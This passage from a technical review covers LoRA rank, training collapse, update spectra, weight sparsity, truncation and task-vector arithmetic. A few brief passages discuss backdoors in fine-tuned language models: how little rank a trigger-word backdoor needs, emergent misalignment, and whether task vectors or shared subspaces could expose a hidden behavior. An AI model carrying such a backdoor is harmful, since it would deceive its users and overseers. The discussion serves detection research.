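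A rank-1 update with three million parameters could store the answers and still be unable to change the model's processing in the way the task requires. The bit count makes the success of rank 1 unsurprising, but only the experiments show that it works.

### Why a higher rank can make training collapse

If capacity were the only consideration, raising the rank could do no harm. Kazakov and Javat (2026), in *Structure Over Scale*, found a case in which it ruined the model. They trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on 5,399 hard maths problems, in one pass, with LoRAs of eight different ranks:

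| LoRA rank | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 79.3% |
| 8 | 78.1% |
| 32 | 77.3% |
| 64 | 73.1% |
| 128 | 4.7% |
| 256 | 2.3% |

Full fine-tuning reached 77.3% in the same setup, but averaged 73.2% over three runs, with a standard deviation of 7.6 points. The differences among the low ranks therefore mean little, but the gap between rank 64 and rank 128 is far too large to be due to chance. Rank 256 failed again in a second run with a different random seed.

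The results at low ranks agree with those of Thinking Machines, who trained the same base model on a related dataset. But Thinking Machines saw no collapse at rank 128. They had chosen the best learning rate for each rank, whereas Kazakov and Javat used the same rate for every rank and acknowledge that tuning it for each one could change where collapse occurs. Kazakov and Javat also report that every method, including full fine-tuning, collapsed when they held the rate constant instead of lowering it during training. This suggests that their rate was already close to the highest at which training remains stable.

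Other evidence points to overly large steps. *Geometry-Preserving Orthonormal Initialization for Low-Rank Adaptation in RLVR* (2026) examines two LoRA variants that start from singular vectors of the original weights, PiSSA from the strongest and MiLoRA from the weakest. Both were unstable in reinforcement learning. Lowering the learning rate over time made MiLoRA nearly as stable as ordinary LoRA, but PiSSA still collapsed late in training. The direction of the updates therefore matters as well as their size.

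Kazakov and Javat doubt that any single setting explains the collapse. Larger batches made it worse, even though they should make each step less noisy. With twice as many answers per step, rank 64 fell to 8.7%. This also halved the number of steps in one pass through the data, but low ranks still learned in that time. Two other kinds of adapter stayed stable in conditions where high-rank LoRA failed. But the best learning rate can differ greatly between adapters, so a comparison at one rate cannot show that their structure protected them.

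A shortage of directions does not explain the collapse either. Kazakov and Javat measured the effective rank of each update, based on how evenly its squared size is spread over the singular directions (n equal shares give a value of n). The effective rank was 4.7 for the rank-8 LoRA, 13.8 for rank 64 and 18.0 for rank 256. The failed rank-256 update used more directions than the successful rank-64 one, though only a small part of what its rank allowed. An earlier conference abstract for *Structure Over Scale* attributed the collapse to degenerate solutions that high-rank adapters make available to the optimizer. The later paper describes a boundary that depends jointly on rank, batch size and other training settings.

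### Procedures and untuned learning rates

Against all this stands a claim that some ordinary tasks really do need high rank. Dennis, Shabahang and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Knowledge Is Not Low-Rank*, fine-tuned Qwen models to follow customer-service procedures. They drew each procedure as a flowchart with decision points, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write conversations that followed paths through it. The models trained on the conversations without seeing the flowchart. Each trained model then talked to 200 simulated customers, and Claude scored the conversations from 1 to 5. These are the scores for task success, meaning that the model followed the procedure correctly to a suitable end:

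| Procedure | Model size | Training conversations | LoRA rank 32 | LoRA rank 128 | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel booking (14 steps) | 3B | 1,912 | 2.54 | 2.10 | 4.11 |
| Zoom support (14 steps) | 8B | 6,264 | 3.99 | 4.14 | 4.50 |
| Insurance claims (55 steps) | 8B | 2,700 | 1.90 | 2.10 | 4.47 |

On travel booking, the LoRA models finished at least 95% of their conversations, but often by skipping decisions or leaving out required information. A second judge, GPT-4.1, also scored full fine-tuning higher in every comparison, though by smaller margins. On insurance claims, it gave rank-128 LoRA 3.33 and full fine-tuning 4.17, a gap of 0.84 points compared with 2.37 under the first judge.

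Dennis and colleagues used a learning rate of 2×10⁻⁴ for every LoRA and 2×10⁻⁵ for full fine-tuning, without tuning them separately. These rates follow the usual tenfold ratio, but they also set the scale α to twice the rank, so the factor α/r in front of BA was 2 at every rank. Thinking Machines kept α at 32, which gives a factor of 2 at rank 16 but only 0.25 at rank 128.

*Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning* (Chen, Villar and Hayou, 2026) shows that, with the usual starting values and a constant factor, the best learning rate is inversely proportional to the square root of the rank. If the rate Dennis and colleagues used was right for rank 16, it was therefore about 2.8 times (√8) too high for rank 128. This could explain why travel-booking scores went down as the rank went up, which they attribute to the nature of procedural knowledge. It does not explain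 why rank 16 was already far behind, at 2.50, or why rank 128 did slightly better than rank 32 on the other two procedures.

Dennis and colleagues give two reasons why a different learning rate would not have helped. One is that full fine-tuning produced high-rank updates, and even the best rank-128 approximation would miss about half of their squared norm. But this limits only how closely a LoRA can copy those updates. A different low-rank update might do the task equally well.

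Their other reason is that the rank-32 LoRA for travel booking predicted held-out conversations better than full fine-tuning did, with a loss of 0.81 against 0.89. This is good evidence against undertraining, but it also counts against rank being the bottleneck, because an adapter without enough capacity should have trouble with its training objective, and this one did not. The rank-16 adapter also seems to have had enough capacity. Its 13 million parameters could store about 26 million bits, or 13,600 per conversation, and conversations of at most 17 turns are unlikely to fill that at about 1 bit per token.

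Overfitting could also explain part of the gap. LoRA's loss on held-out conversations was lowest after the third pass through the data and then rose. Dennis and colleagues say they chose the checkpoint with the lowest held-out loss for full fine-tuning, but for LoRA they list 20 passes and don't mention choosing a checkpoint. They may therefore have scored LoRA models that had trained for too long.

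Tuning the learning rate for each method can change how LoRA and full fine-tuning compare. In *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026) trained 400-million-parameter models to classify prompts as safe or unsafe, using 29,095 labelled examples and LoRAs of rank 16. At the same two preset learning rates that Dennis and colleagues used, full fine-tuning scored 2 to 3 percentage points higher than LoRA when the models trained on the labels alone. Alderete and colleagues then tried six rates for each method on one of their two models. The best rate for both methods was a quarter of the preset. The preset rate had lowered LoRA's score by 3.4 points and full fine-tuning's by only 0.2. In fresh runs at the best rates, LoRA scored 84.4% and full fine-tuning 84.1%, well within the 2-point margin they had set in advance for calling the methods equivalent.

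This is roughly what we would expect from counting bits. A safe-or-unsafe label supplies at most one bit, so the dataset supplies at most 29,095 bits, while the adapter had 8.1 million parameters. In another experiment, Alderete and colleagues trained their other model to write a one-sentence reason after each verdict. LoRA gained 4.0 points and caught up with full fine-tuning, even at the preset rates, although they had expected the longer output to be harder for LoRA. A meaningless sentence of the same length did not help.

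The result does not transfer directly to procedures, because Alderete and colleagues multiplied BA by 16 instead of 2, so the same nominal rate produced larger changes, and the gap that tuning closed was small compared with the one on insurance claims. But untuned comparisons are common in this field. Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rate Matters*, reviewed 64 papers on LoRA variants and found that 46 reported results at a single fixed learning rate. When they tuned nine of the variants and ordinary LoRA, all ten came within 1–2% of one another. Dennis and colleagues have shown that LoRA with common settings learned these procedures much less well than full fine-tuning, but whether the procedures need high rank remains open until someone tunes the learning rate at each rank and picks checkpoints the same way for both methods.

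### What predicts the rank a task needs

The best-supported predictor is the amount of information in the training signal compared with what the adapter can hold. As a rough upper estimate,

rank needed ≈ bits in the training signal / (2 × parameters per unit of rank)

For Llama-3.1-8B, the denominator in this estimate is about 6 million. A supervised dataset of 100 million tokens, at 1 bit per token, therefore gives a rank of about 17. The MATH experiment, with 320,000 bits, gives a rank far below 1. The estimate assumes a well-chosen learning rate and adapters on the MLP matrices. It is accurate to an order of magnitude at most, since Thinking Machines say they cannot yet accurately predict when LoRA will match full fine-tuning.

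The base model's existing abilities also matter, because bringing out a skill it already has takes less new information than adding one. In reinforcement learning, a model that almost never succeeds has very little to learn from, whatever the rank of the update. This may be why Llama-3.1-8B stayed below 4% on Kazakov and Javat's hard problems with every adapter they tried, although they suggest the cause is the amount of pretraining.

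How hard a task is for people is a poor guide to the rank needed to learn it. Memorizing a phone book could require a higher rank than getting better at competition mathematics. The number of steps in a procedure might be a useful predictor, but the evidence so far cannot separate its effect from that of the amount of data. Dennis and colleagues taught an 8B model two procedures, and the one with more steps, insurance claims, also had fewer than half as many training conversations.

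Many unwanted behaviors are also small tasks by this measure. A backdoor that makes a model print a fixed sentence whenever a certain word appears contains perhaps a few hundred bits of information, which should fit easily in a rank-1 update. A low-rank version of the backdoor therefore probably exists, but installing it by full fine-tuning may still produce an update of much higher rank.

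## What rank training uses when nothing limits it

Full fine-tuning tends to produce high-rank updates, even on tasks that a rank-1 LoRA can learn. In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) compared the two methods on MNLI, a task in which a model judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. With RoBERTa-base, a rank-1 LoRA reached 86.8% accuracy and full fine-tuning reached 87.5%, but the full fine-tuning updates had effective ranks above 400, out of a possible 768. It is much less clear how many of those directions affect the model's behavior.

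### Reading the spectrum of an update

To measure an update's spectrum, a researcher computes the singular values of ΔW and asks how quickly their squares add up. The share that the top k directions hold is

(σ₁² + … + σ_k²) / (σ₁² + σ₂² + σ₃² + …)

and the "rank needed for 90% of the variance" is the smallest k that brings this share to 0.9. "Variance" is simply the squared size of the matrix here. Rebuilding the update from those k directions would leave a squared error of at most 10% in the weights, which may be a larger or smaller error in the model's outputs.

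*LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman, Portes et al., 2024) measured the rank of the weight updates during full fine-tuning of Llama-2-7B on up to 20 billion tokens, mostly Python code. The updates needed 10 to 100 times the rank of a typical LoRA, even at the first checkpoint, after 0.25 billion tokens. The rank kept rising with more data and was higher in MLP matrices than in attention matrices.

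As a baseline for these figures, the standard theory of large random matrices predicts that about 2,090 directions account for 90% of the squared size of a 4096×4096 matrix of independent random numbers. In one attention matrix that Biderman and colleagues examined, the equivalent figure for the original weights was about 2,000, and the update's spectrum had a similar shape. They note that adding weak random noise to a weight matrix gives a similar result. A high rank by this measure could therefore mean that training used thousands of directions, or that it used a few and spread small changes across the rest.

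We would also expect their experiment to really need high rank, since billions of tokens can hold far more information than a small adapter can store. Their best LoRA, of rank 256, solved 22.4% of the problems in a programming test, compared with 26.3% for full fine-tuning. On a much smaller set of programming questions and answers, a rank of 256 matched full fine-tuning (49.8% and 49.7%). They did not measure the spectrum there, and they warn that finding high-rank solutions does not rule out low-rank ones.

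Later work compares training methods on the same starting model. Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Dense Supervision, Sparse Updates*, analyzed versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model. One method was on-policy distillation, in which the model writes its own answers and a teacher model gives feedback on every token. The last two columns are medians over the model's matrices:

| Training method | Size of update relative to weights | Stable rank | Share of squared size in top 16 directions |
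|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.83% | 46.5 | 15.3% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.07% | 16.1 | 19.6% |
| On-policy distillation | 0.05% | 9.2 | 28.7% |

The on-policy updates had full numerical rank despite their low stable rank. In the reinforcement-learning run, the top 16 directions accounted for only a fifth of the update's squared size, and the rest was spread over a long tail of weaker directions.

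### Intruder dimensions

Shuttleworth and colleagues also studied how fine-tuning changes the singular vectors of the whole weight matrix, original weights included. They decomposed the matrix before and after fine-tuning, then compared each of the ten strongest output singular vectors of the new matrix with every output singular vector of the old one. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for parallel vectors and 0 for perpendicular ones. If a new vector's best match fell below a chosen threshold, such as 0.5, they called that vector an intruder dimension.

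A vector can resemble none of the old directions even though together they span the whole space. In 768 dimensions, a vector with an equal component along every old direction has a similarity of 1/√768, or about 0.04, to each.

Low-rank LoRAs produced many intruders, while full fine-tuning produced almost none among the top ten directions. A rank-2048 LoRA trained on maths also had none. The likely reason is that low-rank updates are concentrated in fewer directions. An update spread evenly over 400 directions is only 1/20 as strong in each as a rank-1 update of the same size is in its single direction, and this may be too weak to displace what is already in the matrix. *The Intruder Threshold* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) derived a law that predicts, layer by layer, when an intruder will appear. The predicted threshold was accurate to within a factor of two on 82% of layers, and full fine-tuning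 stayed far below the threshold in every layer.

Models with more intruders tend to forget more, meaning they get worse at predicting text like their pretraining data. When Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa LoRAs at several learning rates, the correlation between the number of intruders and the loss on such text was 0.97. For Llama-2-7B it was 0.59. The number of intruders did not correlate significantly with accuracy on the new task in either model.

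To test whether intruders cause forgetting, they then shrank the strongest one in each matrix. In a rank-256 LoRA that had trained Llama-2-7B on maths, cutting these intruders to 30% of their strength undid a third of the forgetting and lowered test accuracy by only 0.1%. In RoBERTa, shrinking a neighboring original direction instead made the forgetting worse. Task accuracy does depend partly on intruders, though, since cutting them to 10% of their strength in a rank-1 LoRA for MNLI lowered it by 18.7%.

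After training on a single task, LoRA models usually forgot less than fully fine-tuned ones, even though they had intruders. They forgot more at high learning rates and when trained on six tasks in a row, accumulating intruders from each.

### LoRA often leaves most of its rank unused

The nominal rank of a LoRA is only an upper limit on the rank of its update. Awofeso, Orvieto and Geiping (2025), in *Understanding LoRA Update Complexity Through Stable Rank*, trained RoBERTa models on three language tasks, using ranks from 1 to the full dimension of the layer and the best learning rate for each configuration. The stable rank of the update grew much more slowly than the nominal rank and stayed within a narrow range. Even at full rank, where LoRA can represent any update, it often did not produce the kind of update that full fine-tuning does.

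The scaling factor α/r is part of the explanation. In Shuttleworth and colleagues' MNLI runs, a rank-768 LoRA had an effective rank below 50 when they fixed α at 8, but above 100 when they set α to twice the rank. Even then, it was well below the 400 or more from full fine-tuning.

The product form of BA probably contributes too. If B and A each act twice as strongly along one direction as along another, and their stronger directions line up, the product acts four times as strongly along the first. When Shuttleworth and colleagues froze A with equal singular values and trained only B, the number of intruder dimensions dropped sharply. The gradients may be concentrated as well. *Subspace Geometry Governs Catastrophic Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) reports that the effective rank of LoRA gradients stayed near 1 regardless of the nominal rank.

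If a rank-64 LoRA learns a task, 64 is at best a loose upper bound on the number of directions the task needs. Training may also never have used the directions available to it when a rank-64 LoRA fails.

### An update can be sparse and have full rank

Reinforcement learning seems to leave most of a model's weights unchanged. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared public models before and after this stage and found that 68.5% to 96% of the weights were the same, versus only 6% to 15% after supervised fine-tuning. But in the four reinforcement-learning models whose rank they report, the update matrices had an average rank between 99.2% and 99.8% of the maximum possible.

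A weight update can be sparse and still have full rank, because rank depends on how many of its rows are linearly independent. For example, a 4096×4096 identity matrix has ones along its diagonal and zeros everywhere else, so 99.98% of its entries are zero. It still has rank 4096, because it returns every input unchanged and so acts in all 4,096 directions. An update can also change every weight and have low rank. If u and v are vectors with no zero entries, the update uvᵀ changes all 16.8 million weights but has rank 1, because every row is a multiple of vᵀ.

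Mukherjee and colleagues trace the sparsity mainly to the training data. A model has less to change when it learns from text it already tends to produce. Supervised fine-tuning on a model's own correct answers left 91.2% of weights unchanged. A preference-training method that normally gives sparse updates left only 6.8% unchanged when the data came from elsewhere. Yu and colleagues likewise found that on-policy distillation gave small, sparse updates, even though the teacher's feedback covered every token.

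They also retrained the model, updating only the weights that had changed the first time. Accuracy on competition maths peaked at 35.1%, compared with 35.5% when every weight could change. Training a random set of weights of the same size reached 32.9%, so the original set was better, but the random set still produced much of the improvement.

### How rounding hides small changes

Some of the weights that appear unchanged did move, but by too little to change their stored values. Developers usually store and release models in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format with only 128 steps between one power of two and the next. Near 0.01, neighboring values are about 0.00006 apart. According to *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026), a typical training step at a learning rate of 0.000003 moves a weight by about 0.000003. That is a twentieth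 of the gap, so rounding erases it. Training software commonly keeps a separate 32-bit copy of the weights, where small steps add up until the rounded value changes.

In a single training step in *AuroraRL* (2026), only 1.27% of the weights that moved in the 32-bit copy of Qwen3-8B still differed after rounding. Over a whole run, many more weights move far enough to change their rounded values, so the share that differs between the first and last checkpoints is far larger.

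The share of weights counted as unchanged also depends on the counting rule. Mukherjee and colleagues treated two weights as equal if they differed by at most 0.00001. For weights smaller than about 0.002, neighboring bfloat16 values are closer together than that, so this rule can miss a real change in the stored number. *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used a tolerance that scales with the weight and found that reinforcement learning left between 36% and 92% of weights unchanged. For one model, DeepScaleR, it counted 53.8% unchanged, whereas Yu and colleagues counted 77.9% with the fixed tolerance.

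Rounding does not fully explain which weights change. Most of the apparent sparsity disappeared when Zhu, Zhang and colleagues raised the learning rate, as they had predicted. But five runs from the same starting model, each on different data, changed many of the same weights. In one set of attention matrices, the overlap (positions changed in both runs divided by positions changed in either) was 0.58, compared with 0.43 if the choices were independent. The changes tended to fall outside the weights that contribute most to the original matrix's strongest singular directions. When the researchers rotated a layer's internal coordinates without changing the model's behavior, the overlap in that layer fell to chance.

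Rounding can also inflate the rank, as small random noise does. It erases the change in some entries but not others, and this irregular pattern could give even a rank-1 update nearly full rank. A rank at 99% of the maximum in a released model is therefore weak evidence that reinforcement learning used many directions, let alone that it needed them.

### Why thirteen parameters can do the work of a full-rank update

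Reinforcement learning can improve a model's maths by training only 13 parameters, yet it produces nearly full-rank updates when every weight can change. Both are possible because the objective doesn't favour low-rank updates, so weights can also drift in directions that have no effect on the reward.

*On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (Ye, Dang and colleagues, 2026) shows that each token contributes a rank-1 matrix to the gradient, the product of an input vector and an error signal at the output. A training step adds up the contributions of thousands of tokens, so the update from even one step can have a high rank.

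Suppose each training step moves the weights by 1 unit along a single useful direction, always the same way, and by 1 unit along each of 4,000 other directions, forwards or backwards at random. After 100 steps, the change along the useful direction is 100 units. The random moves mostly cancel, leaving about 10 units along each of the others. The squared size of the change is then 100² = 10,000 for the useful direction and 4,000 × 10² = 400,000 for the rest. The useful direction therefore accounts for 2.4% of the total squared size, the stable rank is 41, and capturing 90% of the variance takes about 3,600 directions.

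Real updates resemble this in some respects. Ye and colleagues found that the singular values start with a spike, drop quickly and then decline almost linearly. They take the regular decline as a sign that training produced the tail systematically. However, the sorted singular values of a random square matrix also fall fast at first and then almost linearly, so the shape alone does not rule out that the tail is noise.

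### What truncating an update can show

The direct way to find out which part of an update matters is to delete the rest and test the model. In *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025) took models trained by reinforcement learning and kept only the top singular direction of the update to each weight matrix. On average, the truncated models retained 99.17% of the fully trained models' performance on reasoning tests. Models trained by supervised fine-tuning or ordinary distillation needed many more directions.

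The 99.17% figure is a ratio of accuracies, although the paper's abstract describes it as a share of the improvement. If training raised a model's accuracy from 80% to 90%, a truncated model with 99.17% of the trained model's accuracy would score 89.25%, which is 92.5% of the gain. The untrained model would already have 89% of the trained model's accuracy.

A bigger qualification is that Cai and colleagues enlarged the top direction to match the size of the whole update. This multiplies its strength by the square root of the stable rank, so with a stable rank of 16 the direction becomes four times as strong as training made it. Ye and colleagues, who used the same procedure, write that the direction would be too weak to have an effect without the enlargement. If so, the trained model must get much of its improvement from other directions. Cai and colleagues also found that several of the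 other strong directions improved reasoning when tested individually. The top direction seems to be a good substitute for a group of directions that push the model the same way, rather than the only one that matters.

The number of useful directions may be fairly large. In *Learning to Foresee* (2026), the top 10% of directions, again scaled up, recovered over 95% of reasoning performance, while the weakest directions at their original strength added little. In a 4096×4096 matrix, 10% is about 410 directions.

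Truncation can also alter behavior that the reasoning tests do not measure. Ye and colleagues tested truncated models on safety, knowledge and instruction-following, and most scored lower. They conclude that the discarded directions preserve these abilities, but truncation also enlarges the direction that remains, which could explain the lower scores instead. On the safety test, one 7-billion-parameter model scored 77.4% after reinforcement learning and 73.2% after truncation, while Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, apparently the model it started from, scored 78.3%. Removing directions from an update cannot by itself explain a score below the original model's. Testing the top direction at its trained strength would help separate the two explanations. In another model, whose training had included supervised fine-tuning, truncation raised the safety score from 45.2% to 66.1%.

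Yu and colleagues found that the top 1% of directions, scaled up to full size, preserved the reasoning gains from on-policy distillation but not those from supervised fine-tuning. That supervised update does not compress well, but a different update with low rank might still do the task.

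## Task vectors and straight lines between models

Truncation simplifies an update one matrix at a time. Other researchers treat the whole update as a single vector, called a task vector, and scale it, subtract it or add another one to it. These operations often change behavior as intended. For example, subtracting the task vector from fine-tuning on toxic comments cut the share of GPT-2 Large's outputs that were toxic from 4.8% to 0.8%. Results like this show that behavior changes in an orderly way along certain lines in weight space. They don't show that the change involves only a few directions inside the model, and smooth change along the line between two models doesn't show that the models work the same way.

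### One direction by definition

The task vector is the difference between all the weights after fine-tuning and all the weights before it:

τ = θ_fine-tuned − θ_pretrained

Adding a multiple of it to the pretrained weights gives a family of models,

θ(λ) = θ_pretrained + λτ

with the pretrained model at λ = 0 and the fine-tuned one at λ = 1. In this sense every fine-tune is a single direction in weight space, whatever it taught the model. This is trivially true, because two points always lie on a line. For GPT-2 Large the direction is a list of 774 million numbers, and each weight matrix within it may have full rank.

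In experiments, adding half of τ gives a usable model, subtracting τ has the opposite effect of adding it, and adding two task vectors gives a model that can do both tasks. The definition of a task vector does not guarantee any of these results.

### Subtracting toxicity

Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, introduced task vectors and tested all three operations. To make GPT-2 Large less toxic, they first made it more toxic, by fine-tuning it on highly toxic online comments. They then subtracted the resulting task vector from the original model, choosing its scale on held-out data. An automatic classifier rated 1,000 generated texts from each version. The last column gives perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, here from Wikipedia:

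| Version of GPT-2 Large | Toxic texts | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.8% | 16.4 |
| Fine-tuned on toxic comments | 57% | 16.6 |
| Toxic task vector subtracted | 0.8% | 16.9 |
| Random vector of the same size | 4.8% | 16.4 |
| Fine-tuned on non-toxic comments | 1.8% | 17.2 |
| Trained to predict toxic comments badly | 0.0% | above 10¹⁰ |

The random vector is a control that measurements of intrinsic dimension lack. A step of the same size in a random direction changed nothing, so the direction that training found matters for toxicity. However, the experiment subtracts all of τ at once, so it doesn't show how much of that direction matters.

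It also required toxic data. Someone who suspects that a fine-tuned model has a hidden behavior, but does not know what it is, cannot train a vector for it. They can only subtract the model's whole task vector, which also removes everything useful that the fine-tuning added.

Ilharco and colleagues also tested adding task vectors together. They fine-tuned CLIP, a model that matches images with text, on eight image-classification tasks, such as recognizing traffic signs or types of land in satellite photos. Adding the task vectors for two tasks produced a single model with, on average, 98.9% of the accuracy of the two specialized models. Adding all eight produced a model with, on average, 91.2% of the specialized models' accuracy.

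Shrinking a language model's task vector can make it more useful, at least when the model has to remember other tasks. In *Task Vector Descent*, Baumann, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on four kinds of puzzle, in blocks of 32 examples of one kind. After each block, they shrank the task vector it had produced. Shrinking it to 40% of its size raised the share of puzzles the model could solve within four attempts by an average of 41.5 percentage points over the starting model, compared with 30.4 for the full vector. In a separate experiment on continued pretraining, shrinking the vector worked better than shrinking the learning rate by the same factor.

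### Is the model simply linear near its starting point?

The obvious explanation for all this is that fine-tuning moves the weights so little that the model's output changes in proportion. Near the pretrained weights θ₀, the output f for an input x is approximately

f(x; θ₀ + τ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + τ·∇f(x; θ₀)

where ∇f lists how fast the output changes with each weight. Replacing a model by the right-hand side is called linearizing it, and the right-hand side is its tangent approximation. If it were exact, half of τ would produce half the change in output, and the changes from two task vectors would add up.

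Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, tested this explanation on CLIP and found that it does not hold. When they put ordinary task vectors into the tangent approximation, accuracy on single tasks dropped well below that of the real fine-tuned models. They then repeated the experiments on adding and subtracting vectors. For the smallest CLIP model they used, the results were as follows, averaged over the eight tasks:

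| Model | Accuracy after adding all eight vectors | Accuracy on a task after subtracting its vector |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, no vector | 48.4% | 48.4% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 71.4% | 24.0% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, linearized afterwards | 57.1% | 14.8% |
| Linearized before fine-tuning | 76.5% | 10.9% |

Linearizing the model after fine-tuning lost more than half of the gain from adding task vectors, so ordinary task vectors depend on nonlinear effects. But it made subtracting them, where the aim is low accuracy, more effective. Linearizing before fine-tuning improved both addition and subtraction.

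Even linearity would not guarantee that adding task vectors preserves both skills. In a linearized model, adding a second task's vector τ₂ changes the output on the first task's inputs by τ₂·∇f(x; θ₀), which need not be zero. Addition preserves both skills only if each vector leaves the outputs on the other task's inputs unchanged. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues call this property weight disentanglement. They define it as the output splitting into a sum of parts, one per task, where each part depends only on that task's vector and is zero on every other task's inputs. They found that it holds approximately for pretrained CLIP models, within a small region around the pretrained weights, but not for networks with random weights, which suggests that pretraining creates it.

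The definition assumes that the tasks have separate inputs. This assumption fits traffic signs and satellite photos better than toxicity, since the same prompt can lead to a toxic or a harmless continuation. Fine-tuning can also change behavior on inputs unlike the training data, as in emergent misalignment, where training on narrow harmful data produces misbehavior on unrelated questions.

### Task vectors as gradients

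A different explanation starts from how training produces the vector. Suppose fine-tuning consists of a single step of gradient descent on the whole dataset, with learning rate η. The task vector is then −η times the gradient of that task's loss at the pretrained weights. Gradients of different losses at the same point add up, so

θ₀ + α(τ₁ + τ₂) = θ₀ − αη∇(L₁ + L₂)

The right-hand side is one step of training on both tasks together, with learning rate αη, so in this case adding task vectors is exactly the same as joint training.

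Zhou, Solombrino and colleagues (2025), in *On Task Vectors and Gradients*, prove this and show that after further steps the two procedures differ by a term proportional to η², which depends on the curvature of the losses. Practical fine-tuning takes many steps on small batches, usually with a more complicated optimizer, so the theorem applies only loosely. Their experiments on seven image datasets suggest the approximation is still useful. Gradients from the first five passes through the data had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with the gradient from the first pass, and models merged after one pass performed about as well as models merged after full training. If training keeps roughly its initial direction, it also makes sense that stopping partway along τ gives a working model.

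In the doctoral thesis *Model Merging*, which includes this work, Crisostomi (2026) also argues that task vectors inherit low-rank structure from gradients. But even a single gradient step can have a high rank, so researchers have to measure whether a task vector is low-rank in a useful sense.

### Do different tasks use the same directions?

In *Task Singular Vectors*, Gargiulo, Crisostomi and colleagues (2025) split each matrix of a CLIP task vector into its singular directions and kept only the strongest 3%, which is 23 directions for a 768×768 matrix. Average accuracy across 20 image tasks fell by only 1.5% from the fine-tuned models' 91.4%. The pretrained model scores 56.1% on the same tasks, so the truncated updates kept about 96% of the improvement. Unlike the truncation experiments on reinforcement learning, this one did not enlarge the directions it kept, so it is better evidence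 that a modest number of directions produced most of the improvement. However, the result covers only accuracy on the training task, for models that only had to classify images.

If each task needs only a few directions per matrix, do different tasks need the same ones? Comparing whole task vectors suggests not. Ilharco and colleagues found that vectors for different tasks were nearly perpendicular, except for similar tasks such as two kinds of digit recognition. But whole vectors can be perpendicular while their matrices act in the same directions. Take two rank-2 updates to one matrix:

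ΔW₁ = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ
ΔW₂ = u₁v₁ᵀ − u₂v₂ᵀ

Multiplying the two matrices entry by entry and adding the products gives 1 − 1 = 0, so they are perpendicular as vectors. Yet both respond only to inputs along v₁ and v₂ and produce outputs only along u₁ and u₂. Their sum is 2u₁v₁ᵀ, so the second direction cancels out. *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a practical example from Marczak and colleagues, who found substantial overlap between the strongest singular directions of task vectors whose overall similarity was small.

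Such overlap would explain why simple addition works less well as the number of tasks grows. In Gargiulo and colleagues' tests on a small CLIP model, adding eight task vectors raised average accuracy by 22.5 points over the pretrained model, but adding 20 raised it by only 4.4. They then kept only the strongest directions from each task and adjusted them to be perpendicular to those of the other tasks. Merging 20 tasks this way raised accuracy by 21 points.

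Kaushik, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) make a much broader claim in *The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis*. They analyzed more than 1,200 models, including 500 LoRAs for Mistral-7B, 500 image-recognition transformers and 50 versions of Llama-3-8B. For each layer, they stacked the corresponding matrices from all models of the same architecture, subtracted an average and looked for the directions that explained most of the remaining variation. In the Mistral LoRAs, 16 or fewer directions per layer accounted for most of that variation.

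Kaushik and colleagues also tested whether those directions were enough for tasks not used to find them. Five image models outside the collection averaged 91.3% accuracy, and 87.8% after the researchers replaced their weights with the nearest ones in a 16-dimensional shared subspace. On nine held-out language tasks, the original LoRAs scored 73.7 on a measure of overlap with reference answers. After projection onto the shared subspace, they scored 55.8 when the subspace came from 50 other LoRAs, 71.9 when it came from 250, and 72.3 when it came from 450. Using directions outside the shared subspace gave far worse results, so the choice of directions clearly mattered.

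A model described by 16 shared directions still needs more than 16 numbers of its own. If a 768×768 matrix keeps 16 directions on one side and all 768 on the other, each model has 16 × 768 = 12,288 coefficients for that matrix, which specify how it differs from the other models within the shared directions. Restricting both sides to 16 directions reduces this to 256.

The models may also share directions for simpler reasons than a universal tendency of neural networks. Kaushik and colleagues decomposed the complete weights of the image models and Llama models, not just the updates, and the average they subtracted does not remove a common pretrained matrix. Models fine-tuned from the same base could therefore have inherited their shared directions from it. LoRAs contain only updates, but if the 500 adapters started from the same random matrix A, some of their overlap would have existed before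 training. The collections may also be less varied than their size suggests, since dozens of the 177 GPT-2 models come from a single uploader and have nearly identical names. A common base cannot explain the result for nine image networks trained from scratch, whose average accuracy fell only from 81.0% to 77.9% after projection. But that collection is small, and the paper's own suitability score for it was low.

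Even if the hypothesis is right, a shared subspace is an unpromising place to look for a hidden behavior. The method finds directions that explain variation across many models. A backdoor in one model out of 500 adds almost nothing to that variation, so the shared directions may not include it.

### Loss barriers

Adding, subtracting and scaling task vectors all depend on what happens between and around trained models. Linear mode connectivity is the simplest version of this question. It asks whether the loss stays low on the straight line between two models θ₁ and θ₂. The height of the barrier between them is

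barrier = the largest value, for t from 0 to 1, of L((1 − t)θ₁ + tθ₂) − [(1 − t)L(θ₁) + tL(θ₂)]

The first term is the loss of the blended model, and the bracketed term is the same blend of the two models' losses. If the barrier is zero or close to it, the models are linearly connected.

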